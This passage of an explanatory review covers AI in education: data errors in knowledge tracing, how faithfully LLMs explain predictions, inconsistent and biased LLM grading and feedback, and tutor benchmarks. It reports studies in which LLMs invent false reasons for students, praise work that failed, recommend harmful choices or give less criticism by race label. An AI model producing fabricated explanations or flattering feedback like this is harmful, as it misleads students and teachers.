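Padi and colleagues found a serious error in a widely used 2009 log from the mathematics platform ASSISTments. When a question involved two skills, the file listed the answer twice, with the same result in both rows. A feature such as "share of the last ten answers that were right" could therefore include the answer the model was meant to predict. Of 459,208 rows with a skill label, only 283,105 were separate answers.

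Padi and colleagues measured the effect of the duplicate rows with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last-ten feature alone reached 0.965 on the duplicate rows and 0.674 on the first copies. After they rebuilt the file, the full model became less accurate and the results of its explanations changed order. Explanations written from the old model could have reported every contribution exactly and still reflected an error in the spreadsheet.

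The model's AUC was 0.786 on the repaired log and 0.777 on a larger log from 2012. This means that, given one right and one wrong answer, it rated the wrong one as more likely to be correct over a fifth of the time. That may be good enough for choosing the next exercise, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but it is a weak basis for telling a child what she can't do. Predicting the next answer on a platform also differs from measuring what a student has learned. Khalid and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a learning game in which a very simple baseline predicted later test scores better than most knowledge-tracing models' skill estimates did.

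An AI tool can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate record of a student's work. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes a pilot of Colleague AI, a classroom platform that summarises students' conversations with an AI for their teachers. Teachers rated more than 140 of these summaries and found 90% easy to understand but only about two-thirds fully accurate. They rated 66% of the platform's reports on individual students completely accurate. Several teachers said the largest mismatch concerned curious students who had used the chat to test what the AI could do. The reports tended to describe these students as less engaged and in need of academic support, a mistake the teachers could see because they knew the students.

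### Whether the text matches the estimate

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how accurately LLMs put such calculations into words. One of their four datasets came from two Portuguese secondary schools. The researchers trained a model to predict which students would fail the final year and, in a hypothetical scenario, assigned those at risk to remedial classes. Five LLMs then wrote explanations of the decision for 100 of these students, using each student's profile and the three features with the largest Shapley values. The researchers checked whether each explanation gave the right values, correctly stated whether each feature raised or lowered the risk, and put the three features in the right order.

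| Model | Values correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.5% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.3% | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 93.5% | 72.1% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 71.0% | 57.3% |

The two smallest models copied most values correctly but got more than a quarter of the directions wrong. In 86% of the wrong directions across all four datasets, the LLM presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad news.

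For a third of the students, all three features pointed towards passing. This could happen partly because the researchers had set the threshold for remedial classes at a predicted risk of only 10%. The two Mistral models made up reasons for these students, telling some who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o-mini told some students that poor health could affect their schoolwork, although it had been instructed that the prediction did not use health. These are real cases of the same kind of error as "you rushed". They were much rarer in the more expensive models, and leading models have improved since, but a platform that writes thousands of explanations a day has a reason to choose a cheap model.

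Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, went further and checked the advice as well as the text. They estimated how much an advanced mathematics course would change an American student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college. A statistical model made this estimate for each of 9,167 students and split it into a baseline, several contributions and a remainder that the named features did not account for. A large LLM turned these figures into prose, and the researchers trained a small LLM on that prose to produce both the estimate and the explanation from a student's profile. The small model runs on a laptop, so student records need not leave the machine.

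The audit has four layers. It covered 1,834 students whose records were kept out of training, and simulated students for whom the true effects were known.

1. The first layer checks the numbers. The baseline, contributions and remainder must add up to the estimate, and every number in the text must come from the calculation. Of the explanations for real students, 98.8% passed in full, and the failures were mostly slips such as a word for the wrong direction.
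2. The second checks whether the explanation cites the features that matter. The small LLM named the same main feature as the statistical model for 81% of real students. On simulated students it cited no irrelevant features after learning from the true effects. After learning from a statistical model's estimates, about 26% of the features it cited were irrelevant.
3. The third compares recommendations. The small LLM agreed with the statistical model for 98.1% of real students, which sounds excellent until one learns that it recommended the course to everybody. The statistical model had advised 34 students against it, and the small LLM missed all 34.
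4. The fourth counts recommendations that would do harm, which only the simulation can show, because nobody can observe the same student both with and without the course. When about 97% of simulated students stood to benefit, the small LLM recommended the course to 29% of those it would harm, even after learning from the true effects. After learning from estimates, it recommended the course to all of them. The statistical model had already done so for 93%.

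In that last simulation, 99.8% of the explanations passed the check on numbers. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure for a product that gave harmful advice to every student who needed a warning.

The first layer would catch the misstated number in our example but might well miss "you rushed". Pan and colleagues guard against invented causes earlier, by limiting the large LLM to a short list of interpretive phrases taken from the statistical model. Their sample explanation still calls an effect "clearly distinguishable from zero", though the figures beside it include no margin of error.

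In some products, the LLM that gives a score also writes the reasons for it, so there is no separate calculation to check those reasons against. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) tested such reasons for scores of teaching quality. The researchers deleted the sentences that a model had named as most important, then rescored the text. If those sentences had determined the score, it should have changed markedly, but the changes were small and often erratic, even for the models that had written the reasons.

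### What readers prefer and what they learn

In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, Deriyeva and Paassen (2025) asked 12 university educators in Bielefeld to compare three versions of a dashboard based on performance factors analysis. One had no explanations or recommendations, one had explanations and recommendations written by teachers, and one had text written by Qwen 32B, an LLM anyone can download. Each version showed two simulated students. The educators rated their trust in the system and their satisfaction with the explanations of skill and the recommendations.

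They preferred the LLM's text throughout. Its advantage over the teachers' text was 1.34 standard deviations for the explanations and 0.95 for the recommendations, and its advantage over the bare dashboard was larger. On the performance part of the trust questionnaire, it scored 0.96 higher than the teachers' text.

These differences are very large, but they are based on educators' opinions. The study did not check the texts against the estimates, or the estimates against what real students could do. Deriyeva and Paassen describe the LLM's explanations as more extensive and detailed, which may be what the educators liked. In our example, many readers would probably prefer "you rushed" to the faithful version because it offers a reason and a remedy. However, teachers who tried the LLM-based dashboard in *LearnLens* (2025) trusted its descriptions of the data but were wary when it suggested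 changes to their lessons.

*When learning analytics dashboard is explainable* (Chen, 2025) reports an experiment that measured performance instead. Thirty-nine university students, all non-native English speakers, wrote a research paper abstract with the help of an AI. All had a dashboard that scored their progress and writing. For 22 randomly chosen students, it also showed the scoring model's reasoning, suggested improvements and answered questions about the scores. The other 17 saw only charts.

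The abstracts scored about the same, 15.7 points with explanations and 14.9 without, a difference well within chance. On a test of ten multiple-choice questions about how to write abstracts, the group with explanations averaged 90.0% and the other group 81.8%. That gap is statistically significant but amounts to less than one question. Chen concludes that explainable feedback fosters deeper learning. That may be true, but the explanations also contained extra teaching about abstracts, and the experiment did not test whether students learned from that or from seeing how the model had reached its scores.

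Researchers can also test whether people understand a dashboard. In *The Effects of Generative AI Agents and Scaffolding on Enhancing Students' Comprehension* (2024), 117 students of health subjects interpreted charts of two nurses' teamwork. Some had charts with written highlights, some had a chatbot that answered questions, and some had a chatbot that also asked guiding questions. Everyone then answered six questions about a new set of charts without help. The median score was 6 for students who had worked with the guiding chatbot and 5 for the other two groups. This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating, but the charts showed other people's work. Students may find it harder to stay calm when reading charts of their own failures.

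### Whether a faithful account can make a poor estimate worse

A clear and faithful explanation of a poor estimate might mislead people more than no explanation, because it gives them a reason to believe the estimate. Two experiments lend this objection some support.

Khalid and colleagues had 12 university teachers choose tasks for simulated students and decide when to stop teaching. The students were camels learning to travel in space, so that teachers could not rely on subject knowledge. Teachers saw a graph of estimated skill when the system used Bayesian knowledge tracing or performance factors analysis, but only predicted chances of success when it used deep knowledge tracing. They found the versions with graphs more usable and trusted them more. However, students taught with the graphs learned no faster, and teachers stopped before the student had mastered the skills in 16% of sessions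 with the Bayesian graph, compared with 3% without a graph. The Bayesian graph tended to overstate mastery, so the teachers may have trusted it too much. But a program that used the same Bayesian method with a fixed stopping rule never stopped too early, so part of the problem may be how teachers read the graph.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's praise was effective. GPT-4's advice was right 80% of the time. The figures below cover only the cases where the advice was wrong.

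| Wrong judgements when the AI was wrong | Trained tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 52% | 54% |
| AI verdict only | 66% | 76% |
| AI verdict with written reasons | 75% | 80% |

Written reasons made people more likely to follow bad advice but less likely to reject good advice, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. In both groups, though, most of the extra errors appeared when people saw only the verdict. A platform that hid its explanations but still showed its estimates would therefore keep most of the problem. The objection is a better argument for withholding a poor estimate than for showing it without an explanation.

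A faithful account also gives a well-informed reader something to dispute. A teacher who sees only 0.43 can accept it or ignore it. If she sees that hints took off 4 points, and remembers that the pupil spent Tuesday pressing the hint button to see what it did, she can discount that deduction. This works only for readers who can check the explanation. Teachers who tried the reading dashboard in *Designing Gaze Analytics for ELA Instruction* (2025) were concerned about AI-generated insights that they could not verify against the raw data. A pupil at home has less information to check against than a teacher, so this concern applies most strongly to explanations addressed to students.

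Platforms could reduce the risk by stating how many answers an estimate is based on and linking to those answers. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recommends making users stop and consider why a recommendation might be wrong before they act on it. An even simpler way to check a skill estimate is to give the pupil a few new fraction sums and watch how she does them.

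## Consistent feedback and equal treatment of students

If two pupils in the same class both write 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7, an assistant might ask one whether 2/7 is larger than 1/3 and give the other the worked solution. The difference may come from something in their records or from chance. Researchers can't tell which from one pair of replies, so they submit the same work many times, either unchanged or with one detail changed at a time.

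Feedback is consistent if equivalent work gets the same judgement, advice and amount of help, even if the wording varies. On one question of the Munich statistics exam, Herklotz and colleagues found that students with equal points got replies of different length and content. One reply reminded the student that the mode is a measure of central tendency, while another advised revising central tendency and dispersion in general. These students may have given different answers, though, so a stricter test is to submit the same work more than once.

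*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) measured consistency separately from agreement with a human marker, because an assistant can be consistently wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 handwritten university exam papers twice, a week apart, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.96. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between pieces of work rather than from repeated marking, so 1 means that the repeats agree perfectly. On 20 other papers from the same exam, the AI's marks were on average 0.68 points higher than the lecturer's on a 20-point scale. Grading those papers again would probably reproduce most of that difference.

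### Chance in the choice of words

An LLM generates a reply one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a less likely word. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely word. One different word early in a reply can change what the rest of it says.

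In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had each of four models grade the same 23 students' homework five times. The homework consisted of notebooks that combined code, charts and written analysis.

| Model | Students with the same total all five times | Largest gap for one student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.2% | 1.0 point |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.8% | 3.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 13.0% | 5.0 points |
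| GPT-5 mini | 13.0% | 6.5 points |

The newer models did worse, which Hajizada and colleagues attribute mainly to temperature. GPT-4.1 can run at 0, but the GPT-5 models they used cannot run below 1. Their comparison changes both the model and the temperature, but AlGhamdi cites a test that changed only the temperature, in which repeated scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.985 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1.

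Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee consistency, however. GPT-4.1 still gave varying totals to a third of the students in the table. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, also used temperature 0 when two models graded 180 graduate reading reports three times. Grok-4.1-Fast was only moderately consistent, and the ICCs for GPT-oss-120b were below 0.50, which the researchers call poor. This may be partly because most of the reports were similar in quality, since the ICC falls when the reports differ little.

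A high ICC can also describe something no student receives. *CodEv* (2025) queried each of four models 20 times about student code and reported ICCs above 0.97, but these describe the average of the 20 scores. The two kinds of ICC are related by

ICC of the average = k × ICC of one score / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC of one score]

where k is the number of repeats. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.971 for the average of 20 works out at about 0.63 for a single score. A student normally gets one reply, so 0.63 is the figure that matters to her.

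Conversation adds variation that regrading can't reveal. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes oral examinations in which an AI questioned students about their programs. The ICC for a single score was 0.978 when the grading model rescored fixed transcripts five times, but students' scores on two separate examinations correlated at only 0.31. Some of that gap reflects real differences in understanding, because the examinations covered different programs, but the questions also changed. Tutoring conversations vary in the same way, because the tutor's first question shapes what the student says afterwards.

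### Instructions, history and updates

Small changes to the instructions can also alter the feedback. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, then repeated part of the exercise with a reworded marking guide. The models' order from most lenient to harshest stayed nearly the same in Portuguese, but about a fifth of model pairs reversed order in English.

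The grade Grok gave a report also depended partly on which reports it had graded earlier in the same conversation. Zhou and colleagues had it grade 50 of the reports in three ways: each in a fresh conversation, all in one conversation in alphabetical order, and all in one conversation in reverse order. They averaged three runs of each. The ICC was 0.374 between the fresh conversations and the alphabetical order, and 0.532 between the two orders. Both are lower than the 0.67 or better between single runs in fresh conversations, even though averages should agree more closely than single runs. A platform can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each student, but a tutor needs the history of its conversation with that student.

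Updating the model can change every score at once. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian essays, and the average score shifted each time. It fell by 133 points on a scale of 1,000 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. After a change like that, a class whose writing had stayed the same would seem to have got much worse or much better, so schools need to retest the tool after an update. More recent models show the same instability. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of papers under one prompt and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%.

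In Sunkavalli's data, asking one model the same question several times and averaging its scores made them more consistent, but they remained too harsh or too lenient by about the same amount.

Teachers are inconsistent as well. In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), two people and two AI models marked the same exam question twice, three days apart, and the people's marks varied more. Human raters in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) gave 79% of an LLM's written comments a score of 8 or above, against 62% of teaching assistants' comments. But Sunkavalli found that two trained human raters' average scores differed by only about 1% of the scale, while different models' average scores spread 8 to 15 times as widely. Students may get more consistent marking from an LLM than from a teacher, but that depends a good deal on which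 LLM the school has bought.

Most of these studies compare scores, because that is easy to do. An essay can get the same score twice but very different comments, so the figures may well understate how much written feedback varies.

### One essay, many authors

Random variation in feedback is slightly unfair to every student. Variation linked to a student's race, gender, first language or disability is more serious because it can affect the same students every time. To test for it, researchers submit the same essay repeatedly and change only the description of the student who wrote it. Any systematic difference in the feedback must then come from the description.

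Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, did this with 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3 models for comments, first with no description of the student and then with one added sentence, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino." For each label, they picked the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback from a comparison group's: White students for the racial labels, male students for "female", high achievers for "low achiever", motivated students for "unmotivated", and students with no description for the other two labels. The last column gives those 20 words' share of the feedback, excluding very common words and words about the essay topic.

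| Label | Words the student saw more | Words the student saw less | Share without label → with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achiever | should, correct, unclear | consider, potential, compelling | 10.6% → 13.0% |
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% → 8.7% |
| Learning disability | great, easier, shorter | reasoning, analysis, compelling | 3.3% → 6.6% |
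| Black | powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear | 1.0% → 2.9% |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English | evidence, claim, counterargument | 1.7% → 3.7% |
| Asian | respect, culture, polished | evidence, claim, confusing | 2.4% → 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, wonderful | data, detail, contradict | 6.1% → 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting | structure, academic, nuanced | 5.8% → 10.1% |

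Tan and colleagues found that AI feedback gave more praise and less constructive criticism to students labeled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled. Students labeled White were asked for evidence and a tighter argument, while those labeled learning-disabled were asked for shorter sentences. Tan and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern in human teachers, who overpraised minority students and held back criticism, partly for fear of seeming racist.

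The percentages exaggerate the effect somewhat. The researchers chose the 20 words because they were more common in the labelled feedback, then measured them in that same feedback, so some increase was bound to appear. All four models are also well behind today's. However, words about evidence and claims became rarer under four quite different labels, and that pattern is hard to dismiss.

Experiments of this type must account for chance, because a model's replies to the same essay differ anyway. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) therefore measured this variation by resubmitting 300 essays unchanged. The study then presented 600 essays as the work of John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. Feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B differed between John and Emily by more than chance,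 with effects ranging from 0.2 standard deviations for GPT-5 mini to over 1.1 for Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no such difference.

Du and colleagues conclude that the feedback for John offered more choices ("You could have used...") and that the feedback for Emily contained more orders ("Avoid overly complex sentences"). Their count for GPT-4o mini supports this only weakly. Phrases that support a student's independence scored 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was not stated. The student descriptions also differed in name, pronoun and type of school all at once, so any of the three could have caused the difference.

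Tutoring takes several turns, so a small difference in the first reply can grow. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr et al., 2026) tested five LLM tutors, including GPT-5 mini, as they taught a simulated student mathematics, physics and chemistry. The student's instructions stayed the same while the tutor's instructions varied the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. An LLM judge marked whether each reply identified the mistake, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, offered a next step and corrected the student in a suitable tone.

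The researchers measured each gap on a scale where 0 means the differences cancel out and 1 means they all favour the same group, and they treat 0.10 as the smallest gap that matters in practice. The largest gaps were in physics, where the first-language gap averaged 0.281 with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.206 with GPT-5 mini. In mathematics the gaps were mostly in how well the tutor broke problems into steps, while in the two sciences they were mostly in tone. Training a model specifically to tutor raised the first-language gap in mathematics from 0.069 to 0.144. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show whether English learners got better or worse tutoring, and random differences alone would push them above zero.

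Earlier studies differ on who is most affected. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) found the largest differences for income and disability and the smallest for sex and race. UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* found no statistically significant racial bias in scores, but *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reviews a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave different scores to identical writing. The models, tasks and measures all differ, so results for one product are weak evidence about another.

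### When a difference is adaptation

Some differences in feedback are good teaching, since the best reply to a pupil who answers 2/7 depends on what that pupil already knows. The fixed-essay experiment can show that a description of the student changed the feedback, but not whether the change was wrong.

A reasonable test of a difference in feedback is whether it responds to a need this student has and still leads towards the same goal. Differences prompted by racial labels fail the first part. The label "Hispanic" doesn't indicate how well a student writes English, yet it led to more corrections of English, much as the "English learner" label did.

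Differences in feedback based on the "English learner" label are harder to judge. A student still learning English may well benefit from extra comments on verb tenses, but the essay had the same weaknesses in evidence with or without the label. Adding grammar help adapts the feedback to the student, while dropping the comments on evidence lowers the goal, and the student cannot know that a classmate with the same essay was asked for more. Similarly, encouragement for an unmotivated student is welcome alongside criticism but harmful if it replaces that criticism.

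A randomised trial could settle such cases by comparing adapted feedback with ordinary feedback and later testing how well students write unaided. Tan, Du, Zhao and their colleagues tested models without real students, so their results can't show which differences would have helped.

### What the assistant should know about a student

One view is that an assistant should receive no information about a student's race, gender, language or disability. It can't respond to a label that nobody supplies, and a school can check what a platform sends to the model. Some evidence supports this view. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, stating an attribute often had about ten times the effect of the student's real characteristics, which the model could only have inferred from the writing. Names alone also had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels.

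Leaving out the labels doesn't remove every cue, though. A post on Punya Mishra's blog describes a test in which AI tools scored two versions of a passage 50 times each, and the scores depended on whether the writer mentioned classical music or rap. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the Llama 3.1 8B tutor showed almost no gaps with explicit descriptions of students, but a gap of 0.205 in physics when only the student's name changed. In Du and colleagues' study, changing male words to female ones inside the essay shifted the feedback of all six models, but the reverse change did not, which is hard to explain.

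The opposing view is that some students are worse off when the assistant knows nothing about them. An assistant given no description of the student usually writes for someone fluent in academic English. A student three months into learning English may not understand a comment about a "nuanced counterargument", and a dyslexic student may give up if the assistant corrects every misspelling separately. Tan and colleagues think adapting to students may be better than "blindness", provided the platform openly discloses how it adapts. Most platforms currently don't, and a platform linked to school records may pass on attributes that no teacher chose to mention.

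It is probably better to send the model an instruction than a label. An instruction such as "Use short sentences, and comment on the argument as well as the grammar" specifies what a particular pupil needs, while the label "English learner" leaves the model to infer the rest from stereotypes. A teacher can read the instruction, correct it and withdraw it when the pupil no longer needs it. Race and gender don't translate into any such instruction, which is a good reason to leave them out. Instructions need the same fixed-essay test as labels, because a request for short sentences could also reduce the number of comments on evidence.

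## When a helpful reply guides and when it gives the answer

A reply can be true, rest on a correct diagnosis and be the same for every pupil, and still be poor help. Researchers who score tutors have mostly assumed that giving the answer, as the worked solution to 1/3 + 1/4 does, is a fault.

### Eight criteria for a reply to a mistake

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) merges the criteria of four earlier studies into eight. For most of them, a rater reads the tutor's reply and answers "yes", "to some extent" or "no". The rater marks tone as encouraging, neutral or offensive. Guidance can be a hint, an explanation, an example or a question, but it counts only if it is factually correct. Here is one way to score the four replies to the pupil who wrote 2/7.

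| Criterion | Praise | Worked solution | Size question | False correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Locates the mistake | No | No | Partly | No |
| Withholds the final answer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gives guidance | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makes the next step clear | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fits what the student said (coherence) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
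| Tone | Encouraging | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Sounds human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these labels are debatable, but the praise is clearly a problem because it tells the pupil that a wrong sum is right. It still earns the preferred label on three criteria, for withholding the answer, encouraging her and sounding human. If a preferred label earns one point and a partial or neutral label earns half a point, the size question scores 6.5 out of 8, the worked solution scores 4, and the praise and the false correction score 3.5 each.

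Weighting the criteria helps with this. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) gives full weight to mistake location, guidance and coherence, and only 0.05 to tone. On its scale, where the maximum is 4.55, the false correction scores about 1.8 and the praise about 1.1.

Even a weighted total can favour the wrong reply. In one of Petukhova and Kochmar's examples, a student had to work out 6 × 9 + 2 and answered 99. One tutor explained that multiplication comes before addition and scored the full 4.55. Another wrote "Great try! What was your first step?" and scored 3.30, because this does not locate the mistake. The human judges preferred the question. Petukhova and Kochmar credit its scaffolding, meaning temporary support that a tutor withdraws as the student becomes able to work alone. A simpler reason to agree with the judges is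 that the explanation doesn't account for the answer of 99, since a student who added first would have got 6 × 11 = 66. Only the second tutor tried to find out what the student had done.

### How the tutors compared

Maurya and colleagues used the criteria to build MRBench, a benchmark of 192 conversations that end just after a student makes a mistake or shows confusion. Sixty come from sessions between real tutors and primary pupils. In the other 132, a human tutor taught an LLM that played the student. Seven LLMs and an expert human tutor replied to all 192 conversations, and a novice tutor replied to the sixty with primary pupils, for a total of 1,596 replies. Four raters with postgraduate degrees in computer science labelled the replies. They were not required to have teaching experience. Their agreement on the conversations that two of them labelled was an average kappa of 0.71.

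The table gives the percentage of each tutor's replies that received the preferred label. It leaves out coherence and human-likeness, on which most of the LLMs did well.

| Tutor | Identifies | Locates | Withholds answer | Guides | Next step clear | Encourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94 | 84 | 81 | 77 | 74 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 84 | 53 | 76 | 46 | 38 |
| Mistral | 93 | 73 | 86 | 64 | 70 | 15 |
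| Sonnet | 85 | 70 | 95 | 59 | 61 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 55 | 74 | 45 | 43 | 20 |
| Gemini | 63 | 40 | 68 | 38 | 43 | 22 |
| Phi3 | 29 | 26 | 74 | 18 | 12 | 45 |
| Expert human | 76 | 63 | 91 | 67 | 76 | 92 |
| Novice human (60 replies) | 43 | 17 | 80 | 12 | 2 | 90 |

GPT-4 gave away the answer in nearly half of its replies, and Maurya and colleagues called it a good question-answering system but a relatively poor tutor. Withholding the answer means little by itself. Phi3 withheld it in three quarters of its replies but identified the mistake in less than a third. The novices also rarely gave the answer, but often offered only a remark such as "this is a good try".

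All of these models are now old. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* tested four newer ones on conversations from a competition that grew out of MRBench. Between 85.5% and 90.5% of their replies gave good guidance, but the next step was clear in only 46.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies and 63.5% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four. A small model trained to score replies produced these figures, and its judgments of whether the next step was clear matched the reference labels only about 70% of the time. The percentages are therefore rough, though all four models scored lowest on this criterion.

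Tutoring real children is a harder test. In December 2025, 23 German fifth- and sixth-graders worked in Scratch, a programming language made of visual blocks, while talking to a Gemini 2.5 Flash voice tutor that could see their screens. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) scored 1,170 of the tutor's turns on the eight criteria and four more of its own. No turn contained a complete solution, 96% made the next step clear and 98% sounded natural. But in the 603 turns where an error was under discussion, the tutor missed it 61.5% of the time, and a fifth of all turns contained a wrong instruction. In some of the turns that missed an error, the tutor made a sensible remark about something else, but when one child reported that the program had not worked at all, it replied, "Wonderful! Now we have programmed the square."

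Before the lessons, a researcher tested the tutor in a quiet room on 24 planted errors, starting each conversation with a neutral description of what was wrong. The tutor missed 15.7% of errors in this test. MRBench is similar because every conversation ends with the student's mistake in writing. When a child says "yes" or "what now?", the tutor has to find the mistake itself.

### The case for withholding the answer

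MRBench penalises a reply only for revealing the final answer. The rubric that Zhao and colleagues used to compare tutoring across student groups is much stricter. Under that rubric, a reply leaks the answer if it names the key concept, gives a worked example with the same structure as the student's problem, or asks a question with any subject content. The size question, which did best in the table above, would therefore count as a leak.

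Behind all such rules is an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Students learn through the effort of working a problem out.
2. An assistant that gives the answer removes that effort.
3. Students ask for the answer anyway, so the choice can't be left to them.
4. The assistant should therefore withhold the answer.

The questioning tutor's modest gain in Asher and colleagues' trial somewhat supports the claim about effort, although the extra time may explain the gain. But effort helps students learn only if they spend it on the right thing, and beginners often don't. In John Sweller and Graham Cooper's classic algebra experiments, published in 1985, some students solved practice problems in the ordinary way while others studied worked examples. Those who studied examples took less time to learn and later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. Sweller's explanation is that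 a beginner who is searching for the next step has little attention left to notice the pattern that makes the step right. Later research found that the advantage shrinks as learners gain experience and can reverse, because a student who already knows the method gains more from using it than from reading it again.

The fourth-graders in Gabriel and colleagues' study had not yet learned about common denominators, so they were beginners in this sense. If a tutor keeps asking such a pupil questions about 1/3 + 1/4, the pupil has to invent the method.

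How much of the pupil's effort an answer removes depends on what the assistant gives. If the pupil is working on 1/3 + 1/4, "7/12" removes nearly all of it. A worked example of a different sum, such as 1/2 + 1/5 = 5/10 + 2/10 = 7/10, shows the method and leaves the original sum for the pupil. Petukhova and Kochmar's judges similarly accepted a tutor who gave the answer to a smaller step, but not one who gave the final answer. Zhao and colleagues' rubric does not make this distinction. Worse, it counts worked examples with the same structure as the pupil's problem as leaks, although Sweller and Cooper found gains only on problems with the same structure as the examples.

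Whether students ask for the answer anyway depends a good deal on the setting. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to score 9,490 chats for how far students went along with the tutor's guidance. A score of 1 means the student simply follows the guidance, and a negative score means the student sets the agenda. Four collections of benchmark conversations averaged between 0.59 and 0.80, including one of real pupils with human tutors, which averaged 0.76. On two platforms where university students used chatbots built to guide them, the averages were 0.36 and 0.30. Averages for chatbots not built to guide students were just below zero. In one chat, the tutor kept asking questions until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it.

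Neagu and colleagues suggest that a student faces no social penalty for bypassing a chatbot, whereas ignoring a human tutor's question is rude. Only 12 of the German children's 1,216 spoken prompts asked for a complete solution, but these children had a teacher in the room and no grade at stake.

Research on help-seeking distinguishes students who want just enough help to carry on from those who want someone else to do the task, so asking for the answer isn't always laziness. A student who ignores the tutor's question to ask a better one belongs in the first group. Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing guidance often reflects a mismatch between the tutor's plan and the student's goal, and that it doesn't necessarily harm learning. They didn't measure learning, so their scores can't show whether bypassing guidance harms it.

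When a tutor withholds the answer and responds to a plain request with a fourth question, the student may give up or open a general chatbot that will answer at once. There is little direct evidence on frustration. Jacobs and colleagues counted 54 prompts in which children asked to work alone or wanted the tutor to pause, including "No. Could you please be quiet? Thank you". In the LearnLM trial, too, supervising tutors made some edits to correct the pacing.

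So the argument supports withholding the answer from a student who knows enough to make progress, is willing to try, and would otherwise copy it, but not as a general rule.

### When telling is the better help

An assistant should explain the method directly when the student has never learned it. For the fourth-grader, that means working through a similar sum and then letting her solve her own. The assistant should also give the answer when hints have failed. Petukhova and Kochmar's judges, who otherwise ranked step-by-step guidance high, preferred the solution when they could see from the conversation that guidance had not worked.

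Pupils can't work out some things for themselves. One MRBench conversation is about the name of a five-sided shape. A tutor can prompt a pupil to recall the prefix, but if she has never heard the word "pentagon", no question will lead her to it. Guiding is also of little use when a pupil is stuck on something the exercise wasn't meant to teach. A child learning about loops in Scratch gains nothing from guessing which menu contains the "repeat" block.

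A guiding question that suits a student who has just got stuck can exasperate one who has been stuck for hours, as Neagu and colleagues point out. The assistant often can't tell from the chat alone how long a student has been stuck, so it needs a record of earlier attempts or has to ask.

In each of these cases, the assistant can follow the explanation with a new problem for the student to do alone. The student then does the kind of work the explanation spared them, and their attempt shows whether the explanation worked. England's rule that AI products should not give full solutions by default allows this approach.

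### How developers train tutors to guide

Instructions alone often fail to stop a model from giving the answer, because its general training rewarded it for doing what users ask. Developers who want a more patient tutor change the rewards, but they first need a program that can distinguish better replies from worse ones.

Petukhova and Kochmar built such a reward model. Four people compared pairs of MRBench replies and agreed on an order of priorities: factual accuracy came first, then identifying and locating the mistake, then guidance with a clear next step, then addressing the student's main misunderstanding. Not revealing the final answer came fifth, ahead only of clarity. To get more pairs, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 improve or spoil existing replies in one respect at a time. They then trained a small model to give each reply a score r, so that

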